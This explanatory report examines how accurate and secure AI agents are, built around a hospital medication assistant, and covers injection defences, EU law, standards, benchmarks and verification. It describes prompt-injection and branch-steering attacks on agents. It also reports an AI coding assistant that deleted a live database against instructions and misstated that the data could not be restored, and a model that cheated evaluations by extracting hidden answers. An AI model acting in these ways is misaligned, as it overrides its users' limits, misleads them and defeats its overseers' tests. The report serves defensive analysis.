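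CaMeL's security measures also reduce the number of tasks it completes. *SecureClaw* (2026), which compares CaMeL with its own rival design, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that policy checks halved CaMeL's success on the banking tasks. It also found that CaMeL can lose the record of a value's influence when the value only determines whether the program skips a step. The paper's own agent, built on a system with machine-checked proofs, resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off.

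Newer designs try to keep more of the agent's usefulness by checking less. *SPILLWAY* (2026) focuses on an action's target, such as a payment account, and accepts it if it appears in the user's request or in a typed field that a read-only tool returned, or if a fixed rule allows it. *APEX* (2026) turns the request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and where each value may come from. Its developers report that no attacks succeeded on five benchmarks and 0.56% succeeded on a sixth.

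These results may overstate how well the defences work, because AgentDojo's tasks are fairly predictable. On the less predictable tasks of *AgentDyn* (2026), all the defended GPT-4o agents completed far fewer tasks than the undefended one. Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to protect, because the planner has to prepare for every screen that might appear without seeing any of them. The plans in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had about 40 branches each, compared with about four for AgentDojo, and the agents using them kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

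### False values in permitted fields

Suppose the doctor asks the assistant to order amoxicillin at the dose recommended in a specialist's letter, but an attacker has forged the letter and written 50 mg instead of the 500 mg a real specialist would have recommended. CaMeL or FIDES can prevent the letter from changing the patient or adding another order. But the dose has to come from the letter, so a policy that permits the task also permits the false dose. A stricter policy could require every value to come from a trusted source, but it would also block genuine letters.

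Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness, in which an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary that the agent would then send to the right person. *APEX* excludes such cases from its guarantee. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) lists checking the meaning of free text in a valid request as an open question.

Limiting the amount of untrusted information doesn't ensure that actions are accurate either. FIDES can allow a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text to influence an action, on the grounds that a single bit has little room for an attack. This is a sensible defense against hidden instructions, but a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Is the patient allergic to penicillin?" could still kill the patient.

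An attacker can even use false content to influence which of the planner's approved steps an agent takes. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this attack, called *branch steering*, with a fake cookie notice that leads the agent to click through to the attacker's site. The agent is following its plan, which includes a branch for closing cookie notices. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code or asking a second model makes the attack harder, but the researchers designed attacks against both checks.

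Attack counts can also miss inaccurate content. Costa and colleagues excluded some attacks that changed a message's wording but not the agent's steps. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), an agent booked the hotel that the user wanted but quoted reviews containing a planted recommendation for another hotel. The researchers said the benchmark was wrong to count this as a successful attack. They are right about the security of the booking, but the user still received the attacker's advice.

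### Checks before and after acting

Tracking the origin of values doesn't help when the planning model itself makes the mistake. Rabanser and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, said the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The assistant also told him, incorrectly, that he could not restore the data.

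The deletion exceeded the assistant's authority and had an effect nobody had asked for, though no attacker or planted text was involved. A ban in the assistant's instructions works only if the model follows it, whereas the database can reject a command from an account without permission to delete. Replit's chief executive announced afterwards that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

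Software can check other *preconditions*, which are facts that must hold just before an action. For the amoxicillin order, it could confirm that the patient's name and number match and that nobody has just ordered the same drug. It could also give each request a unique number, so that the pharmacy ignores repeats. Typed limits restrict the values in a request. A limit of 1,000 mg per dose would stop the order for 5,000 mg but let through the forged 50 mg.

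*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) compares checks on values, limits on data and tools, and a second model that assesses whether an action fits the user's intent. The second model might detect an unusual dose that a fixed limit would miss. But attackers can adapt to such a check, and the paper cites earlier research in which adaptive attacks got past eight defences more than half the time.

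A system can also ask a person to confirm an agent's actions. The defence in *LivePI* (2026) allows, blocks or holds each tool call for review. Willison warns that people who have to approve everything may start clicking "yes" without reading. Reviewing only unusual orders would reduce this risk. The screen could also show where each value came from, so that a doctor who sees "50 mg, from a letter received today" has a reason to telephone the specialist.

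In a *dry run*, the agent first carries out its plan on a copy of the database, and software lists every change. This is a good way to find unrequested effects, such as a second order or a deleted table. It works less well if the live data change before the real run, or if the action affects an outside system that the hospital can't copy.

Undo limits the damage from errors that get past these checks. Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025), count the undo button and rebooting to a known good state as integrity features. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends that developers measure how well agents recover. Undo works only if the agent cannot delete the backups and somebody notices the error in time. The hospital could hold each order for ten minutes so that the doctor can cancel it. Once the patient has swallowed the drug, restoring the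 database removes the record of what she took but does not reverse the drug's effects.

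## How an accuracy requirement is written

Before the hospital can judge whether these checks are good enough, it has to decide how accurate the assistant must be. A contract that asks for "99% accuracy" doesn't settle this, because it leaves open what the supplier should count, who decides what is correct and how long the figure must hold. A usable requirement has eight parts: the object, the reference value, the measure, the threshold, the population and conditions, the attacker, the period of validity, and what happens on failure. For the assistant's allergy summaries, the hospital could write:

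> For every adult on the hospital's wards, including those whose allergy field is blank or contradicts a letter, the assistant's summary must list the drug allergies that the patient reports. A pharmacist who has interviewed the patient but not seen the summary decides the correct list. The summary may omit an allergy for at most 1 in 200 patients who report one, and may add an allergy for at most 1 in 50 patients who report none. The limit on omissions rises to 1 in 50 if a visitor hands in one letter about each patient, worded to do the most damage, but has no copy of the assistant and can't edit records. These limits apply for twelve months, or until the supplier changes the model or the hospital changes its allergy form. If a monthly check finds more errors than the limits allow, the hospital switches off the summaries the same day, and a pharmacist reviews every order placed since the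 last check that met the limits.

Leaving out any part would let a poor system pass.

| Part | What the hospital wrote | What could pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The allergy list in the summary | An assistant that copies its recommendations into orders perfectly but writes false summaries |
| Reference value | The pharmacist's interview | One that repeats every mistake in the allergy record |
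| Measure | Omissions and additions, counted separately | One that omits an allergy for 1 in 20 patients who have one |
| Threshold | 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 | Any assistant at all |
| Population and conditions | All adult inpatients, blank fields included | One that works only on complete forms |
| Attacker | A visitor with one letter per patient | One that believes every false letter |
| Period of validity | Twelve months, or until a change | One that passed before the supplier replaced its model |
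| Failure | Summaries off, orders reviewed | One that fails every check and stays in use |

It is easy to choose the wrong measure of accuracy. If 10% of patients report an allergy and the assistant omits it for 1 in 20 of them, only 0.5% of all summaries are wrong. The supplier can truthfully claim 99.5% accuracy, although the assistant misses ten times as many allergies as the hospital allows. The requirement also limits added allergies because an assistant that listed every common drug as an allergy for every patient would hardly ever omit a real one.

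The reference value is a compromise. An interview shows which allergies a patient reports, and most people who report a penicillin allergy could take penicillin safely. A supervised test would be more accurate, but the hospital can't test everybody. The requirement also covers only information, so the hospital needs separate requirements for the stored records, the choice of drug and the orders.

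### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes accuracy a legal duty for *high-risk* AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under laws such as the one on medical devices, or if it is meant for a listed purpose such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. The medication assistant would probably count as a medical device, because it recommends treatment.

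The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for products, partly because the technical standards were late. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The European Union also told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product laws protect people equally well. The Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 in those cases, so part of Article 15 may never apply to the assistant.

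**Paragraph 1** requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the Act doesn't define accuracy, "consistent" or "lifecycle". The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, so it may rise as better systems appear. Machine learning researchers often measure consistency by how much a score varies over time, so an assistant that omits 1 allergy in 20 every month would count as very consistent despite its errors.

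**Paragraph 2** tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. It puts no duty on suppliers.

Paragraph 3 requires suppliers to declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. This gives the hospital a figure to hold the supplier to. But Nolte and colleagues read the wording as letting the supplier choose the metric, and research on fairness in machine learning has shown how developers can pick a flattering one. The supplier in the example could declare 99.5%. An annex to the Act makes this somewhat harder by requiring the technical documentation to also give the accuracy for the specific groups of people the supplier intends the system to be used on. Patients with allergies may or may not count as such a group.

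**Paragraph 4**, on robustness, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, for example by having a backup. Systems that go on learning in use must also deal with *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs become later inputs. The mistaken penicillin order that ends up in the patient's medication history creates such a loop. The rule on feedback loops doesn't mention models whose parameters stay fixed after delivery, but Nolte and colleagues argue that their suppliers may still have to address the loop under paragraph 1, since it makes the system less accurate.

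**Paragraph 5**, on cybersecurity, requires a system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. For "AI-specific" vulnerabilities, the supplier must, where appropriate, take technical measures against data poisoning, poisoned components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". The Act does not explain "AI-specific" or "model flaws". Nolte and colleagues suggest treating a vulnerability as AI-specific if replacing the model with a program that follows fixed, human-written rules would remove it.

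Under this test, the visitor's letter with an instruction in white text exploits an AI-specific vulnerability, because a program that looked for the words "drug allergies" would ignore the instruction. The same program would repeat his other letter's plain lie in black type, so that vulnerability isn't AI-specific and the listed measures may not apply to it. The general duty in paragraph 5 might not apply either. The visitor is allowed to hand in letters, so a lawyer could dispute whether he is "unauthorised", and also whether relying on a false letter is a "vulnerability".

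### Robustness and cybersecurity

The line between paragraphs 4 and 5 depends on whether a threat is accidental or deliberate. Nolte and colleagues call this split artificial, because the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 treats both kinds of threat as matters of cybersecurity. The AI Act nevertheless accepts certificates issued under that law as proof of compliance with its own cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificates cover them. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI had put resistance to attack under "technical robustness", and the Commission moved it to cybersecurity only when it drafted the AI Act.

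The difference affects what a supplier must do. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attackers, and the Act requires organisational measures only against accidents. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the standard is higher for accidents because suppliers have more control over their own errors than over what attackers do. For false letters, however, the supplier would have to design for the stricter standard anyway, because a lie and an honest mistake can look the same.

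A high-risk system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on products with digital parts. In 2026 the European Union repeated this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible. The rule doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, and it won't help the supplier of the assistant, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

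Under Article 15, the hospital therefore receives an accuracy measure and a level, both chosen by the supplier. Article 13 adds that the instructions must describe foreseeable circumstances that could change the level. Neither article fixes a reference value or requires a figure for accuracy under a stated attack. The vagueness is partly deliberate, because the same words have to cover exam grading, loan decisions and X-rays, and no single number would suit them all. EU product laws usually state general requirements and leave the details to technical standards, so criticism of the vagueness matters most while those standards are missing.

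### Data free of errors

Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and "to the best extent possible" complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. The Commission's 2021 proposal lacked that qualification and required error-free data, which no developer of a large model could have delivered.

The final wording is achievable but hard to apply. The Act doesn't define an error, so it is unclear whether a correctly spelt but wrong drug name, a disputed X-ray label or a sincere forum post about garlic counts as one. It is also unclear how much checking is "possible". A pharmacist could reread 10,000 old prescriptions in a few months, but a supplier might reasonably reply that nobody does this. A low error rate isn't enough either, since the attacker who changed three labels on a rare combination of drugs left the data 99.97%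 correct. The requirement for representative data doesn't prevent this, because the rare cases are present and only their labels are wrong.

The 2026 amendments did not change this sentence. They moved the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias into a new Article 4a, and kept the rule that a system built without training a model must meet the data requirements only for its test data.

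Article 10 doesn't cover the allergy records the assistant reads when in use. Article 26 requires the hospital to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, but it has no requirement about errors, so a wrong allergy record can meet both conditions.

### The European standards

The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks for separate standards on datasets, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other subjects. The two bodies may base these on international standards only if those are compatible with the Act. A supplier that follows a *harmonised* standard, one that the Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the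 standard covers.

The work is well behind schedule. The first deadline was April 2025 and the second was 31 August 2025. In October 2025, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards by the end of 2026.

| Subject | Document | State |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026 |
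| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft out for comment from May 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Public comment from March to May 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Accuracy in general | prEN 18229-4 | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the quality management standard as the first to support the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes effect as a harmonised standard. EN 18286 sets requirements for how a company organises its work, so a supplier could follow it carefully and still sell an inaccurate assistant, although the supplier's procedures should make that less likely.

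Work on a standard for accuracy has returned to an earlier stage. Accuracy and robustness used to share a draft, and ISS, the Serbian standards institute, closed comments on it in January 2026. The document with that draft's number is now about transparency, though DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German institute's catalogue, still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title. Accuracy and robustness are now two new projects, and DIN lists no draft for accuracy. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy standard will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and will not be specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a limit on how many allergies a hospital assistant may omit. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after the accuracy project began.

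Cybersecurity is further along, with a full draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), whose scope covers poisoning, adversarial examples and the other attacks in paragraph 5. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the catalogue entry for this draft, describes objective criteria for deciding whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". Somebody still has to set that goal, and if the supplier's goal is to block hidden instructions, a defence can meet the criteria and do nothing about plain lies.

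### The international standards

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have published more, but mostly about how to measure accuracy and very little about how accurate a system needs to be.

ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification from 2022, covers *classification*, in which a model sorts inputs into categories. It defines measures such as precision, sensitivity and specificity, and describes how to run a fair comparison, for instance by keeping test cases out of the training data. A supplier that follows it has to be clear about what it counted, but still chooses the measure, the threshold and the source of the correct labels. A written allergy summary isn't a classification unless somebody first reduces it to yes-or-no questions such as "does it list penicillin?". A successor that will add regression, clustering and recommendation was still in development in July, according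 to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The data sheet also lists a planned standard on evaluating accurate language processing systems, which would suit the summaries better.

ISO/IEC 25059, from 2023, is a quality model for AI systems, meaning a structured list of properties that a buyer might care about. The closest of these to accuracy is *functional correctness*, and the standard notes that systems based on machine learning don't usually give correct results in all circumstances. The list also includes robustness, transparency and the ability of a person to intervene. The hospital could use the list to check that it hasn't forgotten a property, but the standard doesn't set a pass mark. A new edition is in development.

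The second part of the ISO/IEC 5259 series, on data for analytics and machine learning, specifies a data quality model, measures and guidance on reporting, according to Genorma's scope summary, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2*. It builds on the characteristics in ISO/IEC 25012 and adds some that matter for training, such as how well a dataset represents the people it describes. The standard is for organisations that want to meet "their data quality objectives", so each organisation sets its own. A developer could report that 97% of its labels are correct and comply fully, even if that is too low for a system that prescribes drugs.

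### Accuracy in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is older than Article 10 and covers the wrong allergy record that Article 10 doesn't. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation responsible must take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, data that are inaccurate for the purpose it uses them for. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed. A patient can therefore insist that the hospital fill in her blank allergy field.

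Whether data are accurate can depend on their purpose. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers are his personal data, but that his wrong answers are not inaccuracies he can have corrected. The script's purpose is to record what he knew on the day, and it does so accurately even where his answers are wrong.

The UK has the same principle in its own version of the GDPR. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes it from *statistical accuracy*, which is how often an AI system's answers match correctly labelled test data. The ICO's guidance on AI says a system doesn't have to be 100% statistically accurate to comply with the accuracy principle. It advises organisations to record a prediction as a statistically informed guess, so that nobody takes it for a fact.

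Either kind of accuracy can be present without the other. An assistant within the hospital's limits is statistically accurate, but if its summary for a doctor wrongly states that a patient has no allergies, that statement is inaccurate personal data about her, even though the other 199 summaries are correct. Conversely, if a well-calibrated model estimates a patient's risk of infection at 4% and she then becomes infected, a record that says "estimated risk 4%" is still accurate. The record would be inaccurate if the software had rounded the estimate to "no infection".

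The hospital needs both the legal principle and a statistical requirement. The legal principle has no threshold, because it protects one person at a time and mostly takes effect once somebody notices a mistake. A statistical requirement can stop a bad system before it harms anyone, but setting one means accepting in advance that some patients will get a wrong summary.

### The complaints against OpenAI

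Language models make the GDPR's accuracy principle much harder to apply because they generate statements about people that nobody has entered in a record. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, has brought two complaints about this.

The first complaint, filed with the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024, concerns a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would also block all other information about him.

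The second complaint went to the Norwegian authority in March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It said he had murdered two of his children and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, which made it more believable to anyone who knew him. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT searched the web to answer such questions and no longer told the story. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and asked the authority to order its removal and impose a fine.

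Progress has been slow. The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. The Irish Data Protection Commission received it in September 2024 and was still handling it in March 2025, when noyb filed the second. That complaint is against OpenAI's American company, because noyb argues that the Irish office doesn't make the decisions about the product. If so, Norway could decide the case itself.

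### Correcting or labelling

OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Whether this notice is enough depends first on what ChatGPT is for. If its purpose is to produce plausible text, a false sentence may be no more inaccurate than a wrong exam answer, and a clear label will stop readers from being misled. The ICO's work on generative AI partly supports this view. The ICO says that how statistically accurate a tool must be depends on its use, so a tool for inventing game plots needs less accuracy than one that summarises customers' complaints. It also expects developers to tell users how reliable the output is.

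People use ChatGPT to find things out. In May 2024, a taskforce of European data protection authorities accepted that the model may produce made-up output because of how it works, but said that users are likely to take the output as fact, including statements about people. The taskforce considered notices useful for transparency but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. Readers also can't tell from a general notice which sentence is false, since the same warning accompanied the correct number of children and the invented murders.

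A second dispute is about whether a language model itself contains personal data or only its output does. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a model stores only numerical relationships between fragments of words, not personal data, so the right to correction applies to the output and not to the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. A web search that produces the correct answer has fixed Holmen's problem if Hamburg is right, but noyb has a case for asking for more than a correct output if a model can contain personal data.

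Correcting the model is also difficult. When Tian and Rizoiu retrained a small model on true capitals, it usually chose the right capital in direct comparisons but still failed in a game that depended on the same fact. An authority that tested a correction by asking "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" could miss a similar failure. Blocking a name is more reliable, but it removes true statements and affects everyone who shares the name.

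"Every reasonable step" probably requires more than a label once a company knows about a specific false statement. OpenAI can't check in advance everything ChatGPT might say about eight billion people, and requiring it to do so would effectively ban ChatGPT. But it can block a false claim that someone was convicted of murder after the victim reports it, and it can have the system look up facts about private individuals or decline to give them. Removing every trace of the claim from the model's parameters demands much more, and how much that helps the victim depends on whether the claim could otherwise still appear in answers to other questions.

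The hospital can correct an error more easily, because the assistant's summary becomes an ordinary record once it is in a patient's file, and a nurse can fix it in seconds. A note that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't justify leaving it wrong. The nurse also has to correct any later summaries and orders that relied on it, which is possible only if the hospital has kept track of them.

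## How accuracy is tested, proved and monitored

A hospital that has set a limit, such as one omitted allergy per 200 patients who report an allergy, still needs evidence that an assistant meets it. The hospital can test the assistant on some patients and count the errors, but the count depends partly on which patients happen to be in the test.

### What a sample can show

Suppose a supplier tests its assistant on 1,000 cases and the assistant gets 950 right. Statisticians report such a score with a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated tests. The simplest version is

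0.95 ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000) ≈ 0.95 ± 0.0135.

Wilson's formula, which is slightly better, gives an interval of 93.5% to 96.2%. A rival system that scores 96% on a separate test of the same size is therefore not clearly better. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many test cases.

A test without any errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, that is about 5%, so a perfect result on 300 cases is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 1%.

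To confirm with the same confidence that the assistant omits no more than 1 allergy in 200, the hospital needs 598 patients who report an allergy and no omissions among them. If only 10% of patients report one, it must interview about 6,000. Even an assistant that omits 1 allergy in 400, half the permitted rate, would pass this test only 22% of the time.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble those the assistant will handle in use. Ten questions about each of 30 patients are not 300 independent cases, because one misleading record can make all ten answers wrong. The calculations also assume that nobody picks cases to cause failure, so they give no upper limit on how often a visitor could succeed by searching for a letter that causes a failure.

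### Errors in the test

A larger test reduces sampling error but does not correct mistakes in the answer key. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, had people check them, and estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. On a test with that many errors, a model that is always right scores 96.7%, and a model that scores 98% must have reproduced some of the mistakes. Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked, so the errors are less of a concern for a buyer choosing between models than for one whose contract requires 98% accuracy.

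Some newer benchmarks have turned out to be much worse. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software. A model has to repair the code, and the repair is checked by running tests that the model can't see. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems (about 82, or 16% of the full set). One test requires a function with a particular name that the problem description doesn't mention, so it rejects correct repairs that use another name.

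The audit also found signs of *contamination*, meaning that test items were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model that has memorised the original repair can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail, so some of the rise in scores came from exposure to the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

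OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review found 27.4% broken, and a panel of engineers found 34.1%. Some tests reject correct solutions, which lowers scores, and others accept incomplete ones, which raises them. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, these models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

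Keeping a test secret protects it against contamination but can make errors harder to find. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the corrected version, released in June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

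Even with a sound answer key, evaluators have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

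| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The interval in the top row accounts for uncertainty from the sample of tasks but not from the choice of scoring rule, so it excludes both of the other estimates.

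The hospital can reduce such problems by writing its own test, using patients the supplier has never seen, and checking the answer key. Checking only the few cases where the assistant and the key disagree takes less work and can raise the assistant's score when the key turns out to be wrong, but it misses any mistakes they share.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

If a supplier refuses to hand over its model, the hospital may have to take the reported score on trust. A *zero-knowledge proof* is an alternative. It convinces anyone who checks it that a statement is true, without revealing the secret information behind the statement. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to test scores. For a public test set, their method works roughly as follows:

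1. The supplier publishes a *commitment* to its model, which is a hash of the parameters. The commitment keeps the parameters secret, but the supplier can't later find different parameters that match it.
2. The supplier runs the model on every case in the test set.
3. For each case, it computes a proof that the committed model produced this answer from this input.
4. It publishes the proofs, and anyone can check them and add up the score. A further proof can cover the addition, so that the separate answers also stay secret.

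Let *h* be the published hash, *f* the model's architecture, *s* the score, and (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) the test cases with their listed answers. The supplier has then proved that

there are parameters *W* with hash(*W*) = *h* for which *f*(*x*ᵢ, *W*) = *y*ᵢ in a share *s* of the cases.

Everything except *W* is public. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a design for large language models, uses a similar public statement, made up of the architecture, the test sequences, a commitment to the parameters and the claimed score.

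Making a proof takes far more computation than checking one. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds per proof, as well as a 219-gigabyte key, for a language model with only 250,000 parameters. Later systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 seconds to check it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, *DiFR* (2025) reports 803 seconds per forward pass, the computation that normally produces one token.

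At that speed, a test with 1,000 one-token answers would take about nine days on one machine. That is practical for a supplier that runs the test once per model, especially since many machines can share the work. But *DiFR* cites an estimate of about 18 days for one 2,000-token answer, so proving a test of long patient summaries would be impractical. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with a constant proof size and checking time. This helps the hospital, but the main obstacle is the computing time the supplier needs to make the proofs.

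### Attested hardware

Another method takes less computation but relies on special hardware. A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read or alter. In a process called *attestation*, the chip can sign a record of the software inside the environment with a key that never leaves the chip.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system in which the supplier loads its encrypted model into a trusted execution environment and the auditor loads encrypted test data and scoring software. The environment runs the test and publishes the score with a signed record that contains hashes of the model, the data and the software. This lets the auditor test the model without seeing it or showing the supplier the test questions.

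The paper's prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors at Amazon. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times leaves out the cost of the sealed environment. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model. A signed score for a compressed model is therefore only indirect evidence about the full one.

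Newer hardware removes most of the slowdown. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that sealed operation on Nvidia's H100 graphics processors reduced throughput by 4% to 8%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reported that answers took about 21% to 30% longer, depending on the model. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the later Blackwell generation also encrypts the links between processors, so a model too big for one processor can be spread over several.

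The drawback is that everyone has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues cite several known attacks on sealed environments. Running the audit on chips from different makers would make a false score harder to produce but increase the risk of a leak, because one compromised chip is enough to expose the model and the test questions.

### What the proof covers

Both methods prove that a particular model produced a particular score on particular data, but not that the listed answers are correct or that the test patients resemble the hospital's. If the answer key lists "no allergies" for a patient who is allergic to penicillin, the supplier can still rigorously prove that its model agrees with the key. South and colleagues accept that an attested score is only as useful as the test.

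A dishonest supplier can exploit this. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model can have a valid certificate of over 99% accuracy on the audit data and still get less than 30% right on new data of the same kind. Their remedy is to audit with data independent of the model and its training data. The hospital can arrange this by making the supplier commit to its model before the hospital chooses the test patients.

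The proof also covers only the model, so a fault in the assistant's database or document search can still make its summaries wrong.

### Is the supplier serving the model it tested?

Most hospitals would send their requests to a model on the supplier's computers, and they can't see which model answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the term *model substitution* for a provider serving a different model from the one it advertises. A provider may do this to save money with a smaller or compressed model, or for an innocent reason, such as sending requests elsewhere when the main model is busy.

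*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers tested. Of the 24 models these resellers offered, 11 failed a check that compares a model's style of answering with known examples. The check is probabilistic, so a failure suggests that the reseller substituted another model but does not prove it. A hospital that buys directly from the developer faces less risk, but the same drop in accuracy would be dangerous in a medical assistant built by an intermediary.

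Asking a model for its name is a poor test of whether a provider is running the model it claims to run, since the provider can instruct the model to give any name. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text written by the original models from text written by compressed versions, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. The probabilities that a model assigns to its words are stronger evidence, but many providers don't release them. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

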